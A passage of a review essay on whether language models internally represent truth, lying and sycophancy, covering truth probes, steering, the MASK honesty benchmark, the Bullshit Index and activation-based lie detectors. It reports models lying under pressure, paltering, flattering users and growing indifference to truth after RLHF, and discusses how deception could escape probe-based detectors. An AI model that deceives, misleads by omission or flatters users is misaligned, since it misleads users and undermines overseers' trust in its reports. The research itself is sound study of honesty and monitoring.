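These probes failed the coherence condition because they did badly on negated sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that the probes did worse than chance in five of six tests, so they tended to call true negations false rather than just being confused by "not". Adding some negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 63%.

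The same paper tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for any score that adds up to 1 across a sentence and its negation, as their probabilities should. The resulting probe met this requirement by detecting the word "not", giving sentences without it an average score of 0.97 and sentences with it 0.04.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that models do represent truth, and that they do so along a single direction. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that there are two directions, which explains the trouble with negation. In their model, the activation for a statement is roughly

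a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The polarity direction t_P also separates them, but with the sign reversed in negated sentences.

A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative sentences finds d = 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated sentences, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G − t_P), so the gap between their scores on this probe is

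2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe works on negated sentences if t_G is longer than t_P, fails if they are equally long, and ranks false sentences above true ones if t_P is longer. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger's model to Qwen3-32B and found that t_G perfectly separated true from false among both affirmative and negated sentences.

The relative strength of the two directions varies by layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. Around that layer, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC close to 0 on negated versions. At layer 12, which Bürger's group had studied, the two directions were about equal. By the middle layers, t_G dominated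 and the probe also worked on negated sentences. The two-dimensional account therefore seems to describe one stage of the model's processing.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether earlier failures came from the probes or from the models. They trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones for six topics. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as working, which is a low threshold. In the 8B model, probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though on half of the topics they worked less well with "or". When they gave the same model random weights, AUROC fell from 1 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes weren't creating the separation by themselves.

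Bao and colleagues conclude that less capable models represent truth less consistently. That is probably part of the explanation, but they read the 8B model at layer 12, where its two directions nearly cancel on negated sentences. Some of its failures might disappear if they read it a few layers later.

### Five kinds of truth in one model

Nearly all of this work used facts about cities, animals and similar topics. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. A language model wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, half of them false. The false ones negate a true statement, change a quantity or swap in wrong information, as in "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark". Every statement appeared as the assistant's answer to "Please tell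 me a fact." For ethics, the user described an action and the assistant replied "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

Within each type, probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five types also transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

The examples are less varied than their labels, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that the model merges all five kinds of truth. The definitional set includes "Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O", while the instructions for writing false empirical statements use "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" as an example. If nearly the same claim can be in both sets, we can learn little about the philosophers' distinction from good transfer between them.

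Most of the logical statements are also familiar, such as "99 < 100", so a model could recall them as it recalls capitals. Poulis and colleagues tested truths that a model has to work out. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" transferred to facts about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. Probes trained on expressions with two operations transferred only weakly to the city facts and scored below 0.65 on expressions with three operations.

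The same limit appeared with facts about cities once the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such sentences reached 0.82, but probes trained on single cities did much worse on them. So this model seems to represent truths it can recall differently from truths it has to compute, whether they are logical or factual. However, Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could answer the harder questions, so it may have had no correct answer to represent.

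For fiction, the answer depends largely on how researchers label the examples. Ying and colleagues count the sentence about Frodo as true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) instead puts fictional statements in a third group, neither true nor false. The transfer result shows that the model represents correct claims about Middle-earth much as it represents correct claims about France. The model could still distinguish them by separately representing whether a claim is about fiction. Researchers could test whether a truth probe tracks literal truth by giving it sentences whose literal and fictional truth values differ, such as "Nobody has ever carried a magic ring to Mordor."

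The ethical data has a similar problem. Its labels record which actions people generally recognise as wrong, and the model's reply is always a verdict, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the verdict is the expected one, without representing moral facts. Transfer between ethics and geography therefore does not support moral realism. At most, it suggests that a model handles the right answer to a moral question much like the right answer to any other question.

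### Flattery and pretending

The probes for the five types performed only slightly above chance on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. To build the dataset for sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with an introduction from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model first chooses A, then switches to D when a physics professor favours D, that counts as a sycophantic lie. In the matching honest case, the professor favours A and the model answers A again. The model agrees with the professor in both cases, which differ only in whether it keeps its original answer.

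It is doubtful that the switch is a lie. Llama switched in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been less confident. Someone who is unsure and defers to a physics professor isn't lying. If the model comes to represent D as correct, a truth probe should score D as true, and its apparent failure would be an accurate reading. The results were much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model had given its first answer a probability above 0.5, or only cases where that answer had been right. This makes honest deference less likely but doesn't rule it out.

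The other set covers what they call expectation-inverted lying. The user writes, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." A false reply, such as "Rome is the name of a country", follows the instruction. Ying and colleagues count a true reply, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", as the lie, because it breaks the instruction and so goes against what the user expects.

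Most people wouldn't call either reply a lie, but the reversed labels help show what a probe detects. A probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0 on this set, and a probe for doing what the user expects should have one near 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither. The instruction to pretend seems to change how the model represents the statements, so that the usual direction no longer separates them.

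A single probe trained on all the data, including both of these sets, did about as well on each set as one trained on that set alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But a linear probe can also succeed by adding up unrelated signals. Suppose the truth of geographical statements affects only the first of two activation numbers, and honesty towards experts affects only the second. The direction (1, 1) then classifies both sets correctly, even though the two signals have nothing in common. In this example, a probe trained on geography would do no better than chance on the other set, which is close to what happened with flattery. Among the five ordinary types, by contrast, a probe trained on one works on the rest.

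The separation from flattery is partly a product of post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the ordinary types (excluding ethics) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8B model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. In the Qwen models, the change in the directions appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models flatter more than base models. They didn't alter the geometry and then measure flattery, so the evidence so far shows only that the two changes occur together.

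### When two probes agree

Ordinary cosine similarity explained these patterns of transfer poorly. It was close to zero for most pairs of probes, including some that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. Llama-70B has 8,192 activation numbers at each layer, but on these statements the activations vary appreciably in fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the other directions and still rank the statements the same way.

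The probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the first activation number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.09) / (100 + 0.09), or 0.998. It is close to 1 because the probes disagree only about the second number, which hardly varies.

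Across pairs of datasets, the new measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (R²), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is not very surprising, because the new measure is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give the test statements (aᵀΣb is their covariance). If the probe trained on the test domain sorts the statements almost perfectly, any other probe with closely correlated scores must sort them well too. The result is a reason to trust the new measure over the cosine when comparing probes, but it adds little evidence about mechanism.

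A near-zero ordinary cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model separates two properties. For example, Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. A firmer conclusion needs their other test, in which they ran the original probe on the new activations. The probe did much worse in some layers but not in others.

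### Removing directions one at a time

To look for general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains and removed its direction from every activation. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each worked across the domains. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test in which a model lies about insider trading.

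After removing these directions and others that several domains shared, they trained new probes on one domain at a time. Most did well on their own domain and close to chance on the rest. They also erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data but lost some of their ability to transfer. The results best fitted directions shared by three to six domains, so the model's representation of truth looks more like a patchwork of partly shared directions than a single direction or a separate one for each domain.

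The directions that work across several domains are fairly convincing, because a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to recur in the others. The domain-specific directions are less convincing. A model wrote most of the statements, and it may have worded false definitions differently from false claims about films. After the shared directions are removed, a probe could learn to detect such wording and still do well on new statements from the same set. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may contain features of this kind.

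### A direction that reads well and steers badly

To test whether a model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which are changes of only about 5 and 7% in the ratio. Without random directions for comparison, it is hard to tell how much these changes mean. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it increased the wrong answer's probability by a larger factor. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more.

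If no intervention on the general direction makes a model more truthful, the direction fails both the causal test for a match and Khalidi's looser standard, which requires a node in a causal network to have effects. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also includes manipulation among its criteria for a valid truth probe. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may only be a sum of specific directions, and that the model uses only the specific ones. In that case, an observer could still use the general direction to detect truth, but it would not correspond to a distinct mechanism.

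But the best direction for reading a property is often a poor one for steering. Suppose the first number in an activation is truth plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe is (1, −1), which subtracts the noise and recovers the truth exactly. On average, true and false statements differ only in the first number, so the natural direction for steering is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which is unrelated to truth.

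Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap between probing and steering in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a series of directions ranging from a probe that corrects for noise to the plain difference in means, steering at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The best truth probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96, but steering along them changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering along the difference in means, which was clearly worse as a probe.

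So Ying's steering result doesn't rule out a general representation of truth that the model uses. The experiment may have steered along a direction that is good for reading truth, when it should have used the difference in means. This can't be the full explanation, because the same procedure produced the specific directions, and most of those helped. For now, the general direction reliably shows whether ordinary statements are correct, but there is no good evidence that the model relies on it to answer.

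### Truth, plausibility and common opinion

A logical consistency check can't show whether a probe detects truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as common belief. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, also adds up to 1.

The usual datasets make the problem worse because common opinion and truth coincide almost completely in them. Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for scientific facts "that are well known to humans", and Ying and colleagues asked for basic, widely known and uncontroversial claims. Where opinion and truth differ, a probe may score better by tracking opinion. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this isn't clearly true.

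*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studied a small model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a line, because this helped it predict what came next. In real text, true and false statements cluster because some writers are more reliable than others. A model trained on real text might therefore learn to recognise what a reliable source would write, which is a little different from what is true. This would include mistakes that reliable sources share. It would also include correct statements about Frodo, which may be why fiction transfers so well.

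Truth is hard to separate from plausibility, meaning resemblance to familiar text. Azaria and Mitchell found that the probability a model assigns to a sentence is a weak guide to whether it is true, since that probability also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are. Their probe predicted truth better, so it wasn't just measuring that probability. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of the same statements and concluded that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

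The best way to separate truth from opinion is to test probes on falsehoods that people believe. Sadeghi and Becker's truth probes did well on TruthfulQA, where many of the false answers are popular misconceptions. A probe trained on opinion alone should do badly on it. But Sadeghi and Becker also trained their probes on TruthfulQA, so the probes may have learned how its misconceptions are worded.

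*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested falsehoods that people once believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The researchers trained probes on ordinary facts from Marks and Tegmark's data and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After Llama-3.3-70B was trained to speak as historical characters, the old beliefs scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for things that were accepted then and are still true. The training had added only 0.05, so the old beliefs must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above a typical falsehood.

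The subject matter of these claims, rather than their former popularity, may explain most of this result, because false claims that the characters would have rejected on the same topics had similar scores. The direction that separated accepted from rejected falsehoods had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the two properties are distinct, but it is an ordinary cosine and has the weakness already described. They also acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

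Their experiment is better evidence than the transfer between Ying's datasets that truth and morality are connected in these models. They trained Llama to give bad medical advice, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible moved 0.28 of the way from false to true, while neutral falsehoods hardly moved. When challenged, the retrained model stood by 56% of a broader set of false claims, and it used 82% of them to reason about later questions. Having the model play a historical character had much smaller effects. Changing what a model treats as acceptable can apparently change what it represents as true, at least on subjects where the two are closely linked.

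## Honesty and accuracy: whether lying differs inside a model from being wrong

A truth probe, if it worked, would show what a model takes to be true. To find out whether the model is lying, a researcher would also have to compare the probe's results with the model's statements. A model is accurate if its beliefs (in one of the undemanding senses discussed above) match the facts, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. On the standard philosophical definition, someone lies if they state what they believe to be false and intend the listener to accept it as true. A speaker can also mislead by leaving out a fact that the listener needs.

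The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying in *On Bullshit*. *The Polite Liar* (2025) explains that Frankfurt's liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas the bullshitter is indifferent to the truth and wants only to make an impression.

Suppose a shopper asks a sales chatbot whether a phone supports 5G. The chatbot answers "Yes, it does", and the phone doesn't.

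| What the model takes to be true | What it aims at | What the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| The phone supports 5G | Informing the shopper | An honest mistake |
| The phone doesn't support 5G | Making the shopper believe that it does | A lie |
| Anything, or nothing definite | Pleasing the shopper, whatever the facts | Indifference to truth |
| The phone doesn't support 5G | Playing a crooked salesman in a game the shopper proposed | Fiction |

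The chatbot could instead mislead by omission. It might say "It has the fastest modem in its price range," which could be true and still leave the shopper with the same false belief. A dishonest answer can also be true by accident, if the chatbot says "yes" to deceive the shopper but is itself wrong about the phone.

The answer is worded the same in every row of the table, so researchers can't classify it from the words alone. They need to know what the model represents as true and, for most of the distinctions, what its goal is.

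### Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to say something false. It might have to draft a press statement for an official who wants to boast about poverty, for instance.
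2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model about the proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions, to check that the answers fit together.
3. Another language model reads all the replies and records which answer each one commits to.
4. A program compares the records. If the statement under pressure contradicts a consistent neutral answer, the model has lied. Comparing the neutral answer with the facts gives its accuracy.

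Some examples have no neutral questions because the prompt gives the model the relevant fact. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but also to lie more often. Computation had a Spearman correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with the honesty score, which is the share of examples without a lie. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −100% to 100%.

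That negative figure should be treated with some caution, because the score also counts evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs as "not lying". A model that answered the neutral yes-or-no questions at random would give three matching answers a quarter of the time, and would then pass both related questions a quarter of the time. It would have a recognised belief in only one case in 16, so it could rarely lie on these questions. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which gives them more opportunities to lie. In the post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, its creators say that other versions of the score gave weaker but still negative correlations. They are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

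Newer models' honesty scores range from about 42% to 96% on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 49%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, reports 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven newer models and found that accuracy still rose with computation. Most of the seven also followed the old trend in honesty, but two were far more honest than that trend predicted and were also at or near the top in accuracy.

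A model can also be less honest but more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false when it judges them fairly harmless. Yet its net accuracy on factual questions was second only to Mythos 5 among Claude models.

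So honesty and accuracy are separate properties of a model's behaviour, and we can infer little about one from the other. A single process of continuing the text could still produce both lies and mistakes, so this separation doesn't show that they come from different mechanisms. The model may also have accepted a claim for the purposes of the task, like the defence lawyer in the discussion of belief.

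The benchmark also doesn't test intent. Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly deceive someone, so whether a reply counts as a lie can depend on how one reads the scenario. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a "rectified" version that doesn't count obvious role-play, and gives dishonesty rates of 1.90% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5. These figures can't be compared with scores from the original version.

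Ren and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the right answer remains available to a model that has lied. After GPT-4o replied under pressure, they took it out of its role and asked whether it had just told the truth. Its answers matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. But a model can check a sentence against its knowledge after writing it, so this doesn't show that it was using that knowledge as it wrote.

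### Indifference to truth

Every prompt in MASK pushes the model towards a falsehood, so a model that lies would get the same score as one that says whatever suits the prompt, true or false. A test that tells them apart would need some prompts where the convenient answer is true.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used such cases and turned Frankfurt's idea into a number. For each statement they estimate the model's belief p, the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question, and record whether it claims that the statement is true. They then calculate the correlation between beliefs and claims:

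r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs for statements the model claims to be true and false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims to be true. The Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|.

For example, if a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, σ is 0.4. If it sincerely claims that only the first two are true, r = (0.8 / 0.4) × 0.5 = 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the opposite of every belief, r is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. If it claims that only the first and third are true, the two averages are equal, so r is 0 and the index is 1.

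Liang and colleagues applied this to a simulated shop. The assistant had private information that a product had the feature the shopper wanted, that it lacked it, or that nobody had specified it. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In Llama-3-8B, this training changed how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

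| Private information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. The models' estimated beliefs changed much less than their claims, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the models less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

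This is good evidence that a model's claims can diverge from its beliefs, but weaker evidence that the model is indifferent to the truth. A seller who knows which phones lack 5G and lies only about those will say "yes" to every shopper who asks about 5G, and so will a seller who never checks. The index depends only on beliefs and claims, so it can't distinguish a selective liar from someone who doesn't care. The trained model also wasn't wholly indifferent, since it still claimed the feature less often when it had information to the contrary.

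*The Polite Liar* reaches the stronger conclusion by definition. It counts any process rewarded for convincing assertions, whatever their accuracy, as producing bullshit, even if there is no bullshitter. That may describe the training fairly, but it doesn't establish how the trained model works. Accurate answers are often the most convincing, so a model could learn to track the truth closely even if the reward doesn't measure accuracy.

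Liang and colleagues also studied paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. After the training, paltering harmed shoppers' decisions nearly twice as much as before, and more than unsupported claims did. The exact figures are uncertain because human raters hardly agreed on which answers contained paltering and the other forms of bullshit. MASK excludes omission by design, so a model could score perfectly on it and still mislead people this way.

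### Lies and mistakes inside the model

The human category of an honest mistake may cover more than one process. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that a model recalls through its associations with the subject from false answers detached from the question. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the two names so often appear together, the error is probably of the first kind. The model produces such errors through much the same internal recall as correct answers, so its activations may not reveal them. Errors of the second kind produce different activations. The paper concludes that the signals people had taken for truthfulness mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something.

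If so, comparisons between lies and mistakes could give different results depending on which mistakes they include. Associated errors would be the harder and more useful comparison, because the model's internal processing in those cases resembles its processing when it recalls a correct answer.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) is one of the few direct attempts to compare lies with errors. Nyoma trained GPT-2, a small model, to answer simple questions correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and then to answer wrongly. A second copy, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. Both models could then give the same false answer, but only the first had also been trained to give the correct one.

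Nyoma's measure, residual rank, treats the activations for all the tokens in a text as a table of numbers. The table's singular values σ₁, σ₂, … show how much the activations spread along successive perpendicular directions, from the largest spread to the smallest. Residual rank is the share that lies outside the top eight:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

In GPT-2 small, the measure averaged 0.165 for triggered lies, 0.077 for the naive liar and 0.076 for honest answers. Nyoma interprets the high value as a sign of conflict between the model's stored knowledge and its output.

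The trigger could explain the difference, though. A text of ten tokens has at most ten singular values, so the measure counts only the two smallest. If a trigger adds two tokens, the measure counts the four smallest. Only the lies contained the trigger, and the two conditions without it had almost identical scores. The naive liar was also trained on ordinary text before Nyoma retrained it, so it may well have retained some information about the right answers.

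Nyoma padded the honest prompts in one test so that all prompts were of equal length, but that test used a different model and compared lies with honest answers, not with errors.

The padding was the word "Note:" repeated many times, which adds length but little variety to the activations. A role-play instruction adds both length and variety. On the smallest chat model, ordinary errors also had a higher residual rank than honest answers, so part of the signal there seems to reflect uncertainty.

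### A perfect score that may mean little

Nyoma also trained a conventional probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on lies in any one subject had an AUROC of 1 on the other two. This doesn't establish that the model has a general representation of lying, because every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Searching the prompts for the words "fiction game" would have separated the lies from the honest answers just as well. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have detected the prompt template.

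In a harder test, Nyoma changed the template as well as the model family, training probes on role-play lies and testing them on a bluffing game, and the reverse. The average AUROC was 0.821, so the probes weren't relying only on the wording of one template. But both tasks still included a request to say something false, which a probe could detect. When Nyoma padded the prompts to equal length in a test across families, one transfer to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the padding, so it is unclear whether the length or the padding caused the drop.

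Steering also gave a misleadingly positive result. When Nyoma added the lying direction while the model answered eight questions, none of the answers contained the correct word, so all eight first appeared to be lies. But the model had given answers like "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest, and none of the eight counted as a lie once Nyoma required a plausible false answer. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying never made it give the true answer.

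There is also little sign so far that a model computes the truth and then replaces it. Nyoma converted GPT-2's intermediate activations directly into words, a method called the logit lens, and recovered the suppressed answer in only 5 to 15% of cases. That is weak evidence, since GPT-2's intermediate layers don't convert cleanly into words. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applied the same method to Llama-3.1-8B, which had been told to lie about the capital of Australia. Before the model wrote a word, the lie had partly formed in its middle layers, at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply.

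### Lying on instruction and lying unprompted

Most of these experiments tell the model to lie, but the lies that matter in practice are those it tells without instruction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared both kinds in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt stated a fact and described a scenario, and a user then asked about the fact. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous version, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model classified the reply.

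The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception overlapped during the reply, with a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception.

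Telling fabrication, omission and honesty apart was much harder. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, where random guessing would get about 33%. A probe trained on spontaneous examples correctly classified 92.5% of the fabrications and 77% of the omissions. The model's activations therefore distinguish fabrication from omission, but differently in spontaneous deception than in instructed deception.

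Luikham also found that the best directions for steering deception came from a token where a probe could hardly detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604). This was the last token of the prompt, just before the reply. Adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score on the spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it made 97% of the fabricated replies honest (28 of 29), and subtracting the spontaneous direction did so for 86% (25 of 29). The sample was small, and random directions also changed 35% of the fabrications.

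This may be because a probe has to classify each reply separately, while a steering direction averages over many. A slight but consistent difference can be lost in the noise of a single reply and still show up clearly in the average. Another possibility is that the direction affects a decision to deceive that the model only makes later.

Luikham's results suggest that instructed and spontaneous deception share part of a mechanism. They don't show that this mechanism is specific to lying rather than error, because the prompt always supplied the fact and there were no honest mistakes to compare. The study covers only one model, and the judge's labels matched a human's about 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission.

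### Steering towards honesty

If honesty has its own mechanism, an intervention should be able to make a model more honest without teaching it any facts. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, tried this on MASK. They took pairs of prompts designed to elicit honest and dishonest behaviour and found the main direction in which the activations differed at each layer. They then added these directions at many layers at once, with a strength at layer ℓ of

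α = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / (2σ²))

This is a bell curve centred on layer μ. If μ is 16 and σ is 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, about 0.61 at layer 12 and 0.14 at layer 8.

In six of seven models, the method produced higher honesty scores than either no steering or steering at a single layer. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 20.8 to 38.0. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering one layer lowered the score from 27.0 to 24.4, while spreading the steering across layers raised it to 33.9. The exception was Mistral-7B, where steering one layer worked better (40.7 against 32.9), though both scores were above the unsteered model's 18.9.

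The steering gave the models no new information, so the gains suggest that some of the models' false statements weren't due to ignorance. But Góral and colleagues only compared different ways of spreading the same directions over the layers. They report no test with random directions, which is a serious gap given Luikham's result. A clean dissociation of honesty from accuracy would also require accuracy to stay the same, and they don't report whether it did.

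Even a clear result might only show that the models can represent an instruction to be honest. Ren and colleagues raised two Llama-2 models' scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points by telling them to be honest. Training the models' activations to resemble those produced by honesty prompts raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Because this internal intervention had about as much effect as the prompt, it may work in the same way.

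### What a lie detector would miss

Companies already use these categories to make decisions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate at which the model lies and measures it with MASK. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company's misalignment condition for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. The essay objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Its coda adds that a week later xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%, and argued that the result mattered less for a coding model.

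A detector that reads activations would depend on the categories even more, because its developers have to choose which examples to call lies. If they train it on instructed fabrications, they assume that the model handles omissions and unprompted lies in the same way, and Luikham's figures show that this assumption can fail badly. Truth probes likewise did little better than chance on answers that a model had changed to agree with an expert. An indifferent model might also escape detection, because if it never works out whether the phone supports 5G, the detector has no conflict between knowledge and statement to find.

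False alarms are just as likely where the model groups together things that people separate. A detector trained on role-play could flag a novelist's dialogue, and one that responds to uncertainty could flag an honest guess. The problem is worse when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 89% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 11% of honest ones, roughly the accuracy of Luikham's best transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception. If one answer in 100 is deceptive, only about 8% of the answers it flags will be deceptive.

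## Sycophancy: whether flattery and false agreement are one thing

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people insincerely to gain something from them. AI researchers use the word for a chatbot that accepts a user's wrong answer, overpraises a weak poem or takes the user's side in a family quarrel. Most researchers leave motive out of the definition because they can rarely observe one. These behaviours all please the user, but they may not have a common cause inside the model.

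### How broadly people use the word

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that 44 covered open agreement with a factual or logical error, while only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or work. Benchmarks that test different behaviours can rank models in conflicting ways. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to rebuttals on factual questions, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which tests for emotional validation and similar behaviour in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least. Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Although 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect.

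Ordinary readers seem to distinguish at least three aspects of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read a conversation and rate the chatbot on a list of statements. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. They kept eight statements, which fell into three groups: uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A"). People trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more. Still, a single general factor accounted for roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in total scores.

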